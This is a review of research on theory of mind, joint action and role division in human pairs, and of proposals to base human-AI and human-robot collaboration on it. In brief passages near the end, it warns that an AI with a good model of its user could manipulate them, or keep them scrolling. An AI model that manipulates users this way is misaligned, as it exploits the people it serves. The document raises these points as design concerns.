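# Theory of mind and role distribution in joint action as models for human-AI collaboration

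## What are theory of mind, joint action and role distribution?

When people work together, each has to form some idea of what the other knows and is trying to do, and they have to settle who does which part. Psychologists call the first ability theory of mind. They study the second, role distribution, within the wider field of joint action. People mostly do both without talking about it. Two people moving a table through a doorway, for example, rarely discuss who goes first.

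A robot or AI system that works alongside a person faces the same two problems, and some researchers have proposed basing such systems on psychologists' findings about human pairs. The ideas come from developmental psychology, the study of movement, linguistics and research on teams, and these fields sometimes use the same word differently.

### Theory of mind

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what another agent knows, wants and intends, and to use this to predict what it will do. Someone who sees a woman searching through her purse assumes that she wants something, perhaps her phone, and that she thinks it is in there. In *Theory of Mind*, the developmental psychologist Wellman (2024) gives this example and describes the ability as a common-sense psychology of beliefs and desires, in which people do what they believe will get them what they want. In 1978 David Premack and Guy Woodruff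 asked whether the chimpanzee has a theory of mind. Child psychologists took up the question and devised a test for theory of mind.

In the false-belief test, a child watches Jill put a toy in a drawer and leave the room. While she is away, someone moves the toy to a cupboard. Jill comes back, and the experimenter asks the child where she will look for it. The right answer is the drawer, since Jill did not see the move, but younger children say the cupboard, where the toy really is. Jill's belief has to be false because, if the toy had stayed in the drawer, a child could answer correctly by reporting its location without considering what Jill believed.

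Wellman reports that children everywhere go from consistently failing false-belief tasks to consistently passing them, typically in the preschool years. Some researchers have claimed that even infants understand false beliefs, but the findings conflict and most of the field is unconvinced. *More Evidence for the Standard Account of Theory of Mind Development* finds that children develop this understanding at around age four and adds that pragmatic factors (roughly, how a child interprets the question) can mask it.

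Understanding false belief is also only one step in a longer sequence. Wellman writes that children in North American and European samples first understand that people can want different things, then that they can believe different things about the same situation, then that a person can simply not know something. Understanding false belief comes next, and the hardest step is understanding that someone can feel one emotion and show another. Much of what a working partner needs to understand probably belongs to the easier steps. When two people carry a table, for example, one may want it against a different wall, or may not know that there is a step behind him.

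Passing the test shows that someone can reason about another mind when asked to, but not that they will do so in the middle of a task, with their attention on something else. Boaz Keysar and colleagues had adults play a communication game that required them to consider a speaker's perspective, and the adults often failed to, although they plainly had the ability. According to *Why are there limits on theory of mind use?* (2010), the difficulty is that adults switch to another person's perspective efficiently but are much less efficient at using what that person knows to interpret what they say. *Conversational expectations account for apparent limits on theory of mind use* disputes that these were failures, arguing that the scripted instructions in Keysar's experiments were uncooperative, so listeners who expected normal, helpful speech misinterpreted them for good reason.

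The gap between having the ability and using it has become important in research on AI, where Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, gave it a vocabulary. They call the ability to predict another agent's behaviour *literal* theory of mind, and the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to that agent *functional* theory of mind. They score the literal kind by how far the predictions miss. For the functional kind they use regret, which is the reward that the best response to this particular partner would have earned, minus the reward the player actually earned, added up over all $T$ rounds:

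$$\Delta_{\text{functional}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (r_t^{*} - r_t)$$

They illustrate this with a game of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent who plays rock a hundred times in a row. A player who notices the pattern after a few rounds and predicts rock every time has almost perfect literal theory of mind. But if the player still chooses rock, paper and scissors equally often, the correct predictions don't improve the score. With one point for a win and minus one for a loss, the player averages zero points a round, where always playing paper would earn one, so the regret is about one point per round. Riemer and colleagues found roughly this pattern in several older open language models, and *EnactToM* (2026) reports a similar gap in seven frontier models.

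An agent can have functional theory of mind without any explicit description of its partner's mind, as long as its behaviour fits the partner's. Riemer and colleagues assume that people, unlike language models, reliably act on their predictions. If Keysar's results are even partly right, people don't always do this either.

### Joint action

In joint action, two or more agents coordinate their actions in time and space to bring about a shared result. This definition stays close to one from 2006 by Natalie Sebanz, Harold Bekkering and Günther Knoblich, which later reviews have adopted, including *Psychological Research on Joint Action* (Knoblich, Butterfill and Sebanz, 2011). That review quotes an older observation by the psychologist Robert Woodworth about two boys carrying a log that neither could move alone. It makes no sense to describe either boy as carrying half the log, because the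 result belongs to the pair.

Two people carrying a heavy table into the next room, one walking forwards and the other backwards, are performing a joint action. In *Joint Action*, Vesper, Abramova and colleagues (2017) use a similar example, carrying a sofa, to explain the mechanisms that psychologists have identified. Several of these mechanisms recur throughout the research on human and machine partners.

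The pair needs a shared goal, but accounts differ on how much this demands of each person. Philosophers generally hold that joint action requires a shared intention, though they disagree about what that is. For Michael Bratman, it can consist of ordinary individual intentions that interlock in the right way, while Margaret Gilbert ties it to obligations that the partners owe each other. Knoblich and colleagues give a more minimal account, in which a person must represent the outcome (the table in the next room), their own part in it, and that the outcome needs support from something else, which they label X. The plan can leave open who or what X is. If that is enough, a partner with little or no understanding of other minds could still take part in some joint actions.

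Most people go beyond this minimum and also represent their partner's task. For example, the one walking forwards knows that the other is walking backwards and cannot see the step. Vesper and colleagues note that people keep track of a partner's task even when doing so harms their own performance. Knowing the partner's task helps when the partner is out of sight. In one experiment, pairs who could neither see nor hear each other coordinated the landing of their jumps because each knew how far the other had to jump.

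Partners who know the task must still coordinate their timing. To lift the table level, each person has to anticipate the other's movement by a fraction of a second, because waiting to see it would be too late. The usual explanation involves *forward models*, which researchers first proposed to explain how people control their own bodies. *Predicting others’ actions through one’s own motor style* describes how the motor system sends a command to the muscles and uses a copy of it to simulate what the body will do and feel next. The motor system then compares the prediction with what happens and uses the error to correct the model. This is why a person reaching for a glass adjusts their grip before feeling its weight.

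Theories of joint action extend forward models from predicting one's own movements to predicting a partner's. The observer matches the partner's movement to one they can make themselves, then runs the forward model for that movement to predict how it will continue. If this is right, people should be best at predicting actions they can perform. Vesper and colleagues cite some evidence for this from a study in which expert footballers read the direction of a kick from the kicker's body better than novices did. *Distinct and content-specific neural representations of self- and other-produced actions* points out that people can also predict a partner's actions without simulation, using abstract knowledge of how an action usually goes.

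A forward model and a theory of mind help people predict different things about a partner. When two people carry a table, a forward model helps one of them predict when the other's end will rise. That person needs a theory of mind to work out that the partner is heading for the wrong room because nobody told him about the change of plan.

A partner can also make their own actions easier to predict. *Signalling*, also called sensorimotor communication, means changing how one performs an action so that someone else can understand it. Pezzulo, Donnarumma and Dindo (2013), in *Human Sensorimotor Communication*, give the example of a person who pushes a shared table in a certain direction to show where and when he intends to put it down. In *Understanding others’ distal goals from proximal communicative actions*, two people carry a sofa, and the one walking forwards exaggerates an upward movement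 to warn the one walking backwards of a staircase. The movement shifts the furniture and informs the partner at the same time, so nobody has to stop or speak. Because both people are holding the same object, the partner can feel the signal through it.

People can coordinate without planning to or reasoning about each other's minds. Two people in rocking chairs who can see each other fall into the same rhythm even when they try to keep their own. Knoblich and colleagues call this *emergent coordination* and distinguish it from *planned coordination*, in which people have a joint result in mind. Synchrony alone is therefore poor evidence that two partners understand each other.

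### Role distribution

Role distribution is how partners divide the parts of a joint task, including who leads and who adapts. The parts often differ in kind. Passing a ball takes a thrower and a catcher, as *The Stance Leads the Dance* observes, and people sharing a task rarely just mirror each other. The parts can also change during the task. In Vesper and colleagues' example, when two people carrying furniture reach a closed door, whoever is closer opens it while the other briefly takes more of the weight.

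A *leader* sets the course or the pace, and a *follower* adapts. *Analyzing gaze and hand movement patterns in leader-follower interactions* argues that the follower has fewer options, and gives the example of two people laying a table. If one starts with the plates, their positions limit where the other can put the cutlery. Leading in this sense need not depend on rank, although Vesper and colleagues suggest that an employer and an employee carrying a sofa might well let their positions at work influence how they coordinate.

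Partners can also coordinate without a leader through *mutual prediction*, in which both predict and adjust to each other at the same time. *Reciprocal information flow and role distribution support joint action coordination* (Curioni, Vesper and colleagues, 2019) describes this as a coupling of forward models, in which each partner acts on a prediction and that action becomes the input for the other's next prediction. The advantage is precision, because both partners correct errors. A leader instead provides steady, predictable input, so only the other partner has to adapt.

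An *assigned role* is given to a partner before the task starts, as when an experimenter tells one participant to lead. An *emergent role* is one that partners settle into during the task without instruction. *The Stance Leads the Dance* attributes emergent roles to asymmetries between the partners in ability, constraints or goals. Information can create such an asymmetry, as when one partner can see the stairs and is therefore the obvious one to steer. Experiments with human pairs suggest that how well an assigned role works depends partly on whether it fits the situation. Emergent roles can appear between people who have a joint plan, even though emergent coordination, like that of the rocking chairs, doesn't require one.

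Role distribution depends on theory of mind because most joint tasks call for complementary actions, and people cannot choose a complementary action without knowing their partner's part. For example, one person should lift when the other is about to lift, but wait if the other has only shifted their grip. *Predictive Mechanisms Are Not Involved the Same Way* argues that co-agents must predict the consequences of each other's actions, as well as their own, to perform the complementary action at the right place and time. *Informing, Coordinating, and Performing* distinguishes understanding what a partner will do next from selecting a response and timing it, which are also necessary. Clear roles, in turn, make a partner's actions easier to predict. Knoblich and colleagues give the example of two footballers, one a specialist in crosses and the other in headers, who use those roles to predict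 each other's runs.

### Joint activity theory

Research on teams has reached a similar view from a different starting point. *Joint activity theory* extends the psychologist Herbert Clark's work on conversation to coordinated work in general. In *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004) call an activity joint only if the parties intend to work together and their actions depend on one another. Two musicians playing the same piece in separate rooms, for example, are not engaged in a joint activity. The paper also sets out three conditions for effective coordination, which Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026) used in *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* as the basis for a questionnaire on how cooperative people find an AI partner.

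*Common ground* is the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that partners take themselves to share. Having the same belief is not enough. In *Common Ground*, Clark (2025) gives the example of two people who each expect to meet at the British Museum at noon. Each must also assume that they both expect this. Clark doubts that chatbots can establish much personal common ground, because they lack human biographies. That seems right about childhoods and hometowns, but less so about the work partners do together, now that some systems remember earlier interactions with the same user.

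*Interpredictability* means that each partner can predict the others' actions with reasonable accuracy and has a duty to be predictable in return. Klein and colleagues say that interpredictability increases greatly when partners can imagine events from each other's point of view, a use of theory of mind.

*Directability* is partners' ability to change what the others are doing as conditions and priorities change. When two people carry a table, the one walking backwards may be following, but has to be able to stop the leader before the table hits the door frame.

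## How do people divide roles when they act together, and when does it help?

When people share a task, sometimes one leads and the other follows, and sometimes both keep adjusting to each other. Early experiments comparing the two arrangements gave conflicting results. In some tasks, having a leader made pairs less coordinated, while in others nearly every pair ended up with a leader. Later work suggests the outcome depends on whether the task gives the partners different jobs and on how much each can see or feel of what the other is doing.

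### With and without a leader

In *Follow you, follow me* (2010), Ivana Konvalinka and colleagues asked pairs of people to tap in time with each other. When only one partner could hear the other's taps, that partner became the follower, because the other had nothing to adjust to. Pairs kept better time when both could hear. Each partner then adjusted the timing of their next tap to the other's last one, so both were correcting errors instead of only one.

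Konvalinka's team also had people tap with a computer that kept a steady beat and did not adjust to them. Curioni and colleagues point out that this worked as well as when two people could hear each other. Apparently a follower can do well with a partner that never adapts, as long as that partner is steady. A person tapping alone is probably less steady than a computer.

The mirror game, which Lior Noy, Erez Dekel and Uri Alon (2011) adapted from an exercise in improvised theatre, is a more open-ended task. Two players face each other, each sliding a handle along a track, and try to make their movements synchronised and interesting. In some rounds one player leads, and in others neither does. When one player leads, the other's movement usually has a visible jitter. *Patterns of Joint Improvisation in Adults with Autism Spectrum Disorder* describes this as a series of small corrections around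 the leader's smooth path. The follower reacts to errors after they happen. At other times both players move smoothly and in close synchrony. Researchers call this *co-confident* motion and take it as a sign that the players are predicting each other.

Expert improvisers in Noy's study matched each other's speed better without a leader. *Coordinated Interpersonal Behaviour in Collective Dance Improvisation* concludes from mirror-game research that being attuned to a partner matters more than having clear roles. That fits the experts' results, but Curioni and colleagues note that novices in Noy's study did better with a leader. Without one, they tended to lead and follow anyway, and had trouble matching speeds. Perhaps novices struggle to invent movements while staying together, and a leader takes over the inventing.

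In *Self-organized complementary joint action* (2015), Michael Richardson and colleagues had pairs of people move objects back and forth between targets on paths that crossed. If both partners took the straight route in synchrony, the objects collided. Nearly all pairs found the same solution, in which one partner went straight and the other curved around. The partner going straight influenced the other's movements more than the reverse, and so was in effect leading. *Coordination and Collective Performance* adds that the pairs arrived at this solution quickly and without communicating.

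Richardson's team reproduced the behaviour with a model that contains no beliefs or intentions. In the model, a repelling force pushes each person's movement away from a collision, and the roles correspond to one person's force being stronger than the other's. The roles also depend on the consequences of colliding. When Eiler, Kallen and colleagues reduced those consequences in *Behavioral dynamics of a collision avoidance task*, the stability and symmetry of the partners' movements changed.

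### Why an assigned role can get in the way

Curioni and colleagues noticed that these tasks made different demands on the partners' movements. Tapping requires only good timing. In the mirror game, partners who match each other's position also match each other's timing. In the collision task, however, partners crash if they both take the best path with perfect timing. Differences between the tasks might therefore explain the conflicting results, with roles helping only when the partners' movements don't naturally fit together.

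Pairs can coordinate mismatched movements, but doing so takes some adjustment. In *Dyadic movement synchronization while performing incongruent trajectories requires mutual adaptation*, an obstacle forced one partner to take a longer path. The pairs still synchronised because one or both partners adapted. The partner with the obstacle sped up, although people acting alone usually slow down to clear one safely. Curioni and colleagues wanted to know whether assigning roles would make this kind of adjustment easier.

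Two people sat on either side of an upright glass panel with two squares drawn on it, one yellow and one white. One square was turned 45 degrees, so the outlines crossed at eight points. Each person traced a square with a fingertip, taking about 1.3 seconds per side, and tried to reach every crossing point at the same moment as their partner. A black cloth hid their faces from each other.

Staying in time with each other is easy when two people trace the same square. People slow down for corners and speed up along straight lines, so their speeds change together. When they trace different squares, one person reaches a corner while the other is in the middle of a straight side. To stay together, the person on the straight side can slow down, or the person at the corner can round it off and keep moving.

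Ten new pairs took part in each of three experiments. In experiment 1, the researchers assigned no roles and told both partners to coordinate. In experiment 2, they randomly chose one partner to lead and keep the practised pace, and told the other to meet the leader at the crossing points. Experiment 3 used the same instructions but replaced the glass with a one-way mirror, so the follower could see the leader but the leader couldn't see the follower. The table gives the average gap between the partners' arrival times.

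| Experiment | Roles | Who could see the partner | Same shape | Different shapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None assigned | Both | 80 ms | 210 ms |
| 2 | Leader and follower assigned | Both | 70 ms | 280 ms |
| 3 | Leader and follower assigned | Follower only | 77 ms | 220 ms |

Roles made almost no difference when both people traced the same shape. When they traced different shapes, pairs with assigned roles who could see each other had errors 70 milliseconds larger than pairs without roles. The difference was statistically significant and amounted to about five per cent of the time it took to trace one side.

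The way people moved helps explain the figures. In experiment 1, both partners slowed down on straight sides and cut corners. Their timing improved over the session, and no leader emerged. In experiment 2, leaders traced their own square in the same way whatever the follower was tracing, roughly as the researchers had asked. Followers cut corners but did not consistently adjust their speed, and the pairs did not improve. In experiment 3, the leaders were just as unresponsive, but the followers compensated fully by cutting corners, slowing down on straight sides and speeding up around corners.

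Curioni and colleagues conclude that the roles caused problems only when partners could also see each other clearly. Followers who knew that the leader could see them may have expected help and made less effort. Leaders may have been distracted by seeing their partner's finger move at a different speed from their own, and leaders in experiment 2 were in fact less predictable. The mirror removed both problems. It also gave the partners an obvious reason for the roles, because only one of them had the information needed to adapt.

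This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The most informative comparison is between experiments 2 and 3, which used the same instructions and differed only in the mirror, but the paper's main text reports no direct test of the difference in timing. A rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations (80 and 60 milliseconds) gives a t value of about 1.9 with 18 degrees of freedom, just short of the usual threshold for significance. The claim that pairs in experiment 3 did as well as pairs in experiment 1 is also uncertain. Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data, favoured "no difference" by only about 2.5 to 1 and 2.2 to 1, and Curioni and colleagues themselves urge caution about this result.

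The samples were also small, and the team did not randomly assign people to the experiments, since it designed the third in response to the second. A few unusually good or bad pairs could account for much of a 60-millisecond gap. A larger study could randomly assign pairs to the three conditions. It could also vary what followers believe about the leader's ability to adapt, as Curioni and colleagues suggest, to test whether followers hold back because they expect help.

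It is also uncertain what the partners were learning to predict. Curioni and colleagues argue that pairs in experiment 1 improved because they predicted each other more accurately, since people who only reacted to their partner would always have lagged behind. But *Successful coordination emerges from aligned self-predictions in a dynamic motor interaction* notes that most such experiments measure only the joint result, which makes it hard to tell whether people are predicting their partner or the effects of their own actions. Pianists, for example, synchronise better with recordings of their own playing than with recordings of other pianists. Some of the improvement in the tracing task could have come from people getting better at predicting their own finger movements.

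### When two people do better than one

Two measures of a division of roles are good timing and whether two people do better with it than one person would alone. Earlier studies had mixed results. Pairs turned a crank to a target faster than individuals did, but were no better at swinging a pendulum. Pairs also have the advantage of a second arm in any task that an individual does with one hand.

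In *Role specialization enables superior task performance by human dyads than individuals*, Takai, Fu and colleagues (2025) removed this advantage by comparing two people using one hand each with one person using both hands. Participants held robotic handles connected by simulated springs to the ends of a virtual beam. They had to move the beam forwards to a target in one to two seconds while keeping it nearly level.

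The beam always looked the same on the display, but the point it turned about differed between two versions. In the even version it turned about its centre, so both hands had the same leverage. In the uneven version it turned about a hidden point far to the left, nine simulated metres from the left hand and ten from the right, so the hands had slightly different leverage.

In the uneven version, pairs started out no better than individuals, but by their last five successful trials they were tilting the beam less. By then the partner on the left, who was closer to the hidden pivot, was moving ahead of the other and pushing harder. Pairs succeeded in about 95 per cent of trials in this version, and individuals in about 92 per cent. In the even version, no consistent roles developed and pairs did worse than individuals, succeeding in about 51 per cent of trials compared with 84 per cent.

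The partners had no instructions about roles. The experimenters told them that they were in separate experiments and should ignore each other, and a board and headphones kept them from seeing or hearing each other, so they could influence each other only through the beam. In an earlier study by the same group, when people could not feel the beam's forces through the handles, no roles appeared and the beam tilted more. So the pairs in the uneven task seem to have found their roles by touch. Neither partner had reason to think about the other's beliefs or intentions. Because they did not know that they shared a task, this was hardly a joint action by the usual definition. Together with Richardson's model, the result suggests that useful roles can emerge with little or no theory of mind.

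Takai and colleagues conclude that pairs outperform individuals only when roles emerge spontaneously. They support this with more than half a million simulated trials, which showed that the uneven beam did not force people into roles, because partners could also have succeeded by moving alike or with the right-hand partner leading.

Still, the two versions of the task differ in more than whether roles appeared. Both hands turn the beam in the same direction when the pivot is far to the left, but in opposite directions when it is in the centre, which may make a mismatch between two people harder to correct. Individuals also specialised in the uneven version, with the left hand leading the right, so specialisation alone can't explain why pairs did better than individuals. Takai and colleagues suggest that one person finds it demanding to make two hands do different things, while each member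 of a pair has only one hand to control. They may be right, but then the benefit of roles would depend partly on how people control their own hands.

The study was small, with sixteen participants, and the main analysis excluded one pair as an outlier. *Two are not always better than one* (2022), the group's earlier account of the study, reports that everyone did the even version before the uneven one, so practice may have contributed to the pairs' later success.

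The word "only" in the conclusion also seems too strong. Takai and colleagues cite an experiment on remotely operated machines with roles assigned beforehand. One operator controlled a load's vertical movement and the other its horizontal movement, and together they did better than one person using both hands. Those roles matched the way the task was divided. In Curioni's second experiment, both partners had the same view and nothing about the task made one of them the natural leader. How well a role fits the task may therefore matter more than whether it was assigned or emerged. Roboticists have since tested similar arrangements with a person and a robot.

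### Who does more of the work

Roles often give one partner more work than the other. In the uneven beam task, the left-hand partner pushed harder, apparently without either partner noticing. In other tasks, people knowingly choose between an option that is easier for them and one that is easier for their partner.

Suppose two people have to move an object to a target, each covering part of the way, and one of them chooses the route. One route requires 5 units of effort from the chooser and 2 from the partner. Another requires 4 from the chooser and 6 from the partner. A chooser trying to save their own effort would take the second route, and so would one who mainly wanted the shares to be nearly equal. But the first route is better for the pair because it takes 7 units of effort in total, compared with 10 for the second.

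In *Rationality in Joint Action* (2019), Georgina Török and colleagues had partners take turns moving an object on a touchscreen. People tended to choose paths that kept the pair's combined effort low, rather than simply the path that was easiest for themselves or for their partner. Török and colleagues call this being *coefficient*. In *Efficiency is prioritised over fairness when distributing joint actions* (2020), James Strachan and Török tested whether people would divide work efficiently or equally, and found that they prioritised efficiency.

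This matches how people behave in many everyday tasks. Two people carrying a sofa, for example, don't keep count of who opened the last door. But moving an object across a touchscreen takes very little effort, so an unfair share is easy to accept. People might care more about fairness if one of them always got the harder job, or if the job were exhausting.

Efficiency also depends on each partner knowing what the other will contribute. If Curioni's explanation of her second experiment is right, the followers held back because they expected the leader to do some of the adjusting. They may have been willing to do their share but underestimated it.

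### Knowing both roles

People can also swap roles, which requires some understanding of each other's parts. Developmental psychologists have studied role swapping in young children, partly because Michael Tomasello and others regard it as a sign that a child understands a joint activity as a whole.

In a study by Malinda Carpenter, Tomasello and Tricia Striano (2005), an adult held out a container for an infant to put a toy in. The adult then gave the infant the container and kept the toy. Some infants aged 12 and 18 months held out the container for the adult. To do this, they had to take over the adult's earlier action rather than just repeat their own.

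Felix Warneken, Frances Chen and Tomasello (2006) compared children aged 18 to 24 months with three young chimpanzees in problem-solving tasks and social games with an adult human. At a set point the adult stopped taking part. Every child tried at least once to get the adult to rejoin, for example by gesturing, while none of the chimpanzees did. Warneken and colleagues took this as evidence that the children were trying to restore a shared goal. However, three chimpanzees is a very small sample, and their partner belonged to another species.

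In a later study, Fletcher, Warneken and Tomasello (2012) gave chimpanzees a fairer test by pairing them with each other on tasks that required two complementary roles. Both chimpanzees and children aged three and five managed to coordinate the roles. Having played one role helped children when they switched to the other, but it did not help chimpanzees. Fletcher and her colleagues suggest that children form a picture of the whole task that includes both roles, while chimpanzees learn mainly their own.

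If that is right, an animal can play its role in a joint task without learning much about its partner's. This may be enough while the roles stay fixed, but someone who has to take over from a partner halfway through needs to know more.

### Roles that keep changing

In most of these experiments, people kept their roles once they had settled into them, but roles in ordinary work are less stable. Two people cooking dinner may start with a dish each, then rearrange who does what when they notice the onions burning. *Towards fluid human-agent collaboration* (2025) calls this *fluid collaboration*, meaning work in which people often change how they divide the tasks without having planned to.

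One study examined role division using Cooperative Cuisine, a computer game based on *Overcooked!* in which two players prepare meals against the clock. Fifteen pairs played in four kitchens for five minutes each. The players sat in separate rooms and could talk through headsets. Each kitchen posed a different problem. For example, one had a narrow gap that both players needed to pass through, and another put the players on opposite sides of a counter, so they had to hand ingredients across it.

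One pair began by making separate meals. About a minute in, they realised they would not finish an order in time and agreed aloud to divide the work differently. One player then chopped ingredients while the other supplied them and ran the stove. Another pair divided the kitchen between them from the start. After about two minutes, the player who served failed to deliver a meal and was stuck in the wrong part of the kitchen for longer than usual. The players talked briefly and swapped jobs for about half a minute. Then, without discussing it, they returned to nearly their old arrangement, except that the other player now served.

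Some of the coordination seems to have required theory of mind. In one game, a player started to assemble a burger with raw meat, and her partner corrected her at once. To do so, the partner had to recognise that the player was making a burger even though the steps were wrong, and that she did not know the meat needed cooking. In another game, two players reached the narrow gap together, and one stepped aside without a word within about two seconds. According to the paper, this could have involved predicting the other player's intentions, following a simple rule about movement, or both. These observations inform the design of an artificial partner for the same game.

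To measure how fluid a collaboration is, they look at each piece of equipment or task, which they call a *unit*, and list who acted on it in order. The fluidity score is the number of times the unit changed hands, divided by the number of times it could have:

$$F_u = \frac{T_u}{n-1}$$

Here $T_u$ is the number of times the unit changes hands and $n$ is the number of actions on it. Suppose Red and Blue use a cutting board in the order Red, Red, Blue, Red, Blue, Blue. With six actions, the board could change hands five times. It does so three times, so the score is 3/5, or 0.6. If the order were Red, Red, Red, Blue, Blue, Blue, the board would change hands once and the score would be 0.2. Each player uses the board three times in both cases, so the score reflects how often they switch, regardless of how much each does.

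The pair that changed its approach after a minute first divided the work by meal, then by equipment. Before the change, each soup scored 0 because one player made it alone, while the cutting boards scored 0.54 and the ingredient dispensers 1.0. Afterwards, the soups scored about 0.4 each, and the boards and dispensers fell to 0.07 and 0.2.

A second score, *pattern dynamics*, summarises a whole game. It is the lower of two averages, the average fluidity of the meals and the average fluidity of the equipment. If the meals average 0.4 and the equipment 0.1, the score is 0.1, which means the pair mostly kept to a division by equipment. A higher score means the pair didn't keep to either division throughout the game.

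They also measured how evenly the players shared the steps of each task, which they call *intertwinement*. With two players, the score for a task is twice the share of steps done by the player who did fewer, and these scores are averaged over all the tasks. If one player does three of the four steps in making a soup, the score for that soup is 2 × ¼, or 0.5. The average across the four kitchens was above two thirds, so pairs usually worked on the same meals together.

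The pattern-dynamics score was a poor guide to how well a pair did. In the first kitchen, two pairs with low scores, 0.03 and 0.05, earned 25 and 85 points, while two with high scores, 0.28 and 0.29, earned 35 and 95. The five best pairs, all with more than 180 points, had scores between 0.18 and 0.31, towards the upper end of the range. So the best pairs did tend to change how they divided the work, but some weaker pairs changed just as much. The paper suggests that success depends on making the right change. It also attributes differences in performance to experience with game controllers and with the partner. With fifteen pairs, it would be hard to separate these influences.

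The pattern-dynamics score can also be high when players have barely changed how they coordinate. In the third kitchen, a circular corridor too narrow for passing, one pair agreed early on to always walk anticlockwise and did so for the whole game, which took both players to almost every workstation in turn. Their score was 0.345, one of the higher ones, because the player using each piece of equipment kept changing. Another pair never discussed a plan, and each player ended up working on one side of the kitchen. Their pattern-dynamics score was only 0.137, and they earned slightly more points in the game, 140 against 120.

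## What have researchers proposed to borrow for AI, and is the human pair the right model?

Research on human pairs can help designers of AI systems in three ways. It can provide a *mechanism* to build into the machine, such as a method for predicting what a partner will do next. It can identify a human *habit* that the machine should fit. For example, people use a partner's gaze to guess where the partner will go, so a robot that looks where it is heading is easier to avoid. It can also provide a *vocabulary* for describing and measuring teamwork, as when Attig and colleagues based a questionnaire about AI partners on Klein's conditions for coordination.

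Each kind of borrowing needs different evidence. Researchers have to show that a mechanism works in the machine, whether or not people use it. For a habit, they have to show that people keep it when working with a robot, since people may not treat a robot as they treat a colleague. A vocabulary only has to identify differences that affect how the work goes.

People may use forward models to predict each other's movements. An engineer could give a robot a forward model of its human partner even if people turned out not to use them. But a designer who wants people to anticipate the robot by simulating its movements needs to know that people do this with robots. Belhassein, Fernández-Castro and colleagues (2022), in *Addressing joint action challenges in HRI*, reviewed the evidence and found no consensus. Watching another person move disturbs people's own movements, but in some experiments watching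 a robot did not. Other experiments found that watching humanoid robots did, and a study of muscle activity found that people simulated the movements of both robots and humans, but simulated human movements more strongly.

### Thought partners

In *Building Machines that Learn and Think with People*, Collins, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) propose designing AI systems as *thought partners* that help people plan, learn, debate and write. They say a good thought partner understands its user, behaves in ways the user can understand, and knows enough about the world for the two to work from the same facts. Understanding the user includes knowing what the user is wrong about and how much time and memory they can give to the problem.

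Researchers mostly propose borrowing mechanisms. For example, cognitive scientists have built Bayesian models of how people infer each other's beliefs and goals, and Collins and colleagues want engineers to put such models into AI systems explicitly, rather than hope that similar abilities emerge from training language models on more data.

One of their examples is WatChat, a system that explains why a computer program did something surprising. If a programmer adds the text "1" to the number 1, expecting 2, and gets 11, WatChat looks for the mistaken belief that would have led the programmer to expect 2, then generates an explanation that corrects it. Another system, CLIPS, can infer from the request "Can you prepare the vegetables while I knead the dough?" that the shared goal is to make a pizza.

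People make sense of each other by attributing goals and beliefs, and researchers also want machines to suit this habit. A machine is easier to understand if its actions make its goals plain. But Collins and colleagues distinguish a *human-centric* system, which suits the way people think, from a *human-like* one, which resembles a person. They want the difference between human and machine to stay obvious.

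They acknowledge that no medical system yet meets their three criteria and that some cognitive scientists reject the theories they draw on. An AI system with a poor model of its user could pursue the wrong goal, and one with a good model could manipulate the user.

Current models also leave out much of what matters in long-term collaboration. In *Meaningful Long-Term Thought Partnerships of Minds and Machines* (2026), Collins, Wong and colleagues write that models of theory of mind handle a limited set of beliefs and goals, and that models of joint planning usually concern how two agents can finish one task as fast as possible. People who work together for years also care about whether the arrangement is fair, what they are learning and whether they enjoy it. A mentor may want to help a junior colleague without embarrassing them, which means thinking about how the colleague will interpret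 the offer. Long-term partners also invent their own terms for things they often discuss. Researchers have begun to model some of this, such as how people judge what someone else will find fun, but each model covers only a few considerations.

### Mutual theory of mind

*Mutual theory of mind* means that a person and an AI system each form a model of the other and revise it as they interact. Qiaosi Wang and Ashok Goel proposed it as a framework for conversations between people and AI systems. In *Bridging the Gap*, Ashktorab, Bouneffouf and colleagues summarise it as a process in which the system forms a picture of the user from what they say, the user infers that picture from the system's reply, and the user's response leads the system to revise it.

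Ashktorab and colleagues think each side also needs a *second-order* model, meaning a model of how the other side sees it. Suppose Maya asks an AI assistant to fix a Python program. The assistant's first-order model might include the fact that she is new to Python, and its second-order model might include her mistaken belief that it has tested the fix. The first-order model could help the assistant explain the code more simply, and adding the second-order model could also help it recognize that it should warn her the code is untested.

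They also want each side to be able to see and change the other's model. Maya might look up the assistant's estimate of her Python skill and correct it with a slider. People can't directly see or edit a colleague's opinion of them, so this part of the proposal goes beyond the human pair, even though the name comes from psychology. It also works better in one direction, because the assistant can display its model of Maya, but her model of the assistant is in her head, so she would have to write it down or let the assistant guess.

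Ashktorab and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have hardly studied whether second-order models improve human-AI collaboration. They also warn that these models could be harmful when the person and the AI system have different goals. A social media company, for example, could use them to keep people scrolling.

*Expedient Assistance and Consequential Misunderstanding* (2024) uses short fictional scenarios to explore mutual theory of mind between people and AI systems. In some, it makes people more productive and creative. In others, the person's model of the AI system doesn't match the system's model of the person, and the misunderstanding has material consequences. Because the scenarios are invented, they can illustrate how such a system might go wrong but can't establish how often it would.

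### Joint action with robots

Roboticists have borrowed more directly from research on joint action. *Some essential skills and their combination in an architecture* (2016) turns findings from psychology and philosophy into a list of skills for a robot. Bratman holds that partners who share an intention must agree on parts of a plan that fit together, so the robot must be able to negotiate a plan. Negotiation depends on common ground, so the robot also has to keep track of what its partner knows. During the task, it has to recognise its partner's actions, predict their effects and coordinate its own actions with the partner's.

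Belhassein and colleagues say that joint action depends on coordination, planning and motivation. Motivation is easy to overlook in a laboratory, where people have agreed to take part, but at work, people who lack it may stop using the robot.

Researchers report that copying human social skills into robots one at a time can backfire. In one study, people found a robot unsettling when it nodded, but not when it combined the nod with a hand gesture. A robot's pleasant personality can also lead people to expect too much of it. They may then monitor it less, and lose interest when they discover its actual abilities.

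Belhassein and colleagues think better communication would help, and they use three kinds of uncertainty described by John Michael and Elisabeth Pacherie to work out what a robot needs to communicate. A person about to carry a table with a robot may not know whether it will help (*motivational uncertainty*) or which end it will take (*instrumental uncertainty*). Even if both have settled on the same plan, the person may not know that they have (*common ground uncertainty*). A robot that moves to one end and announces that it is ready to lift reduces all three.

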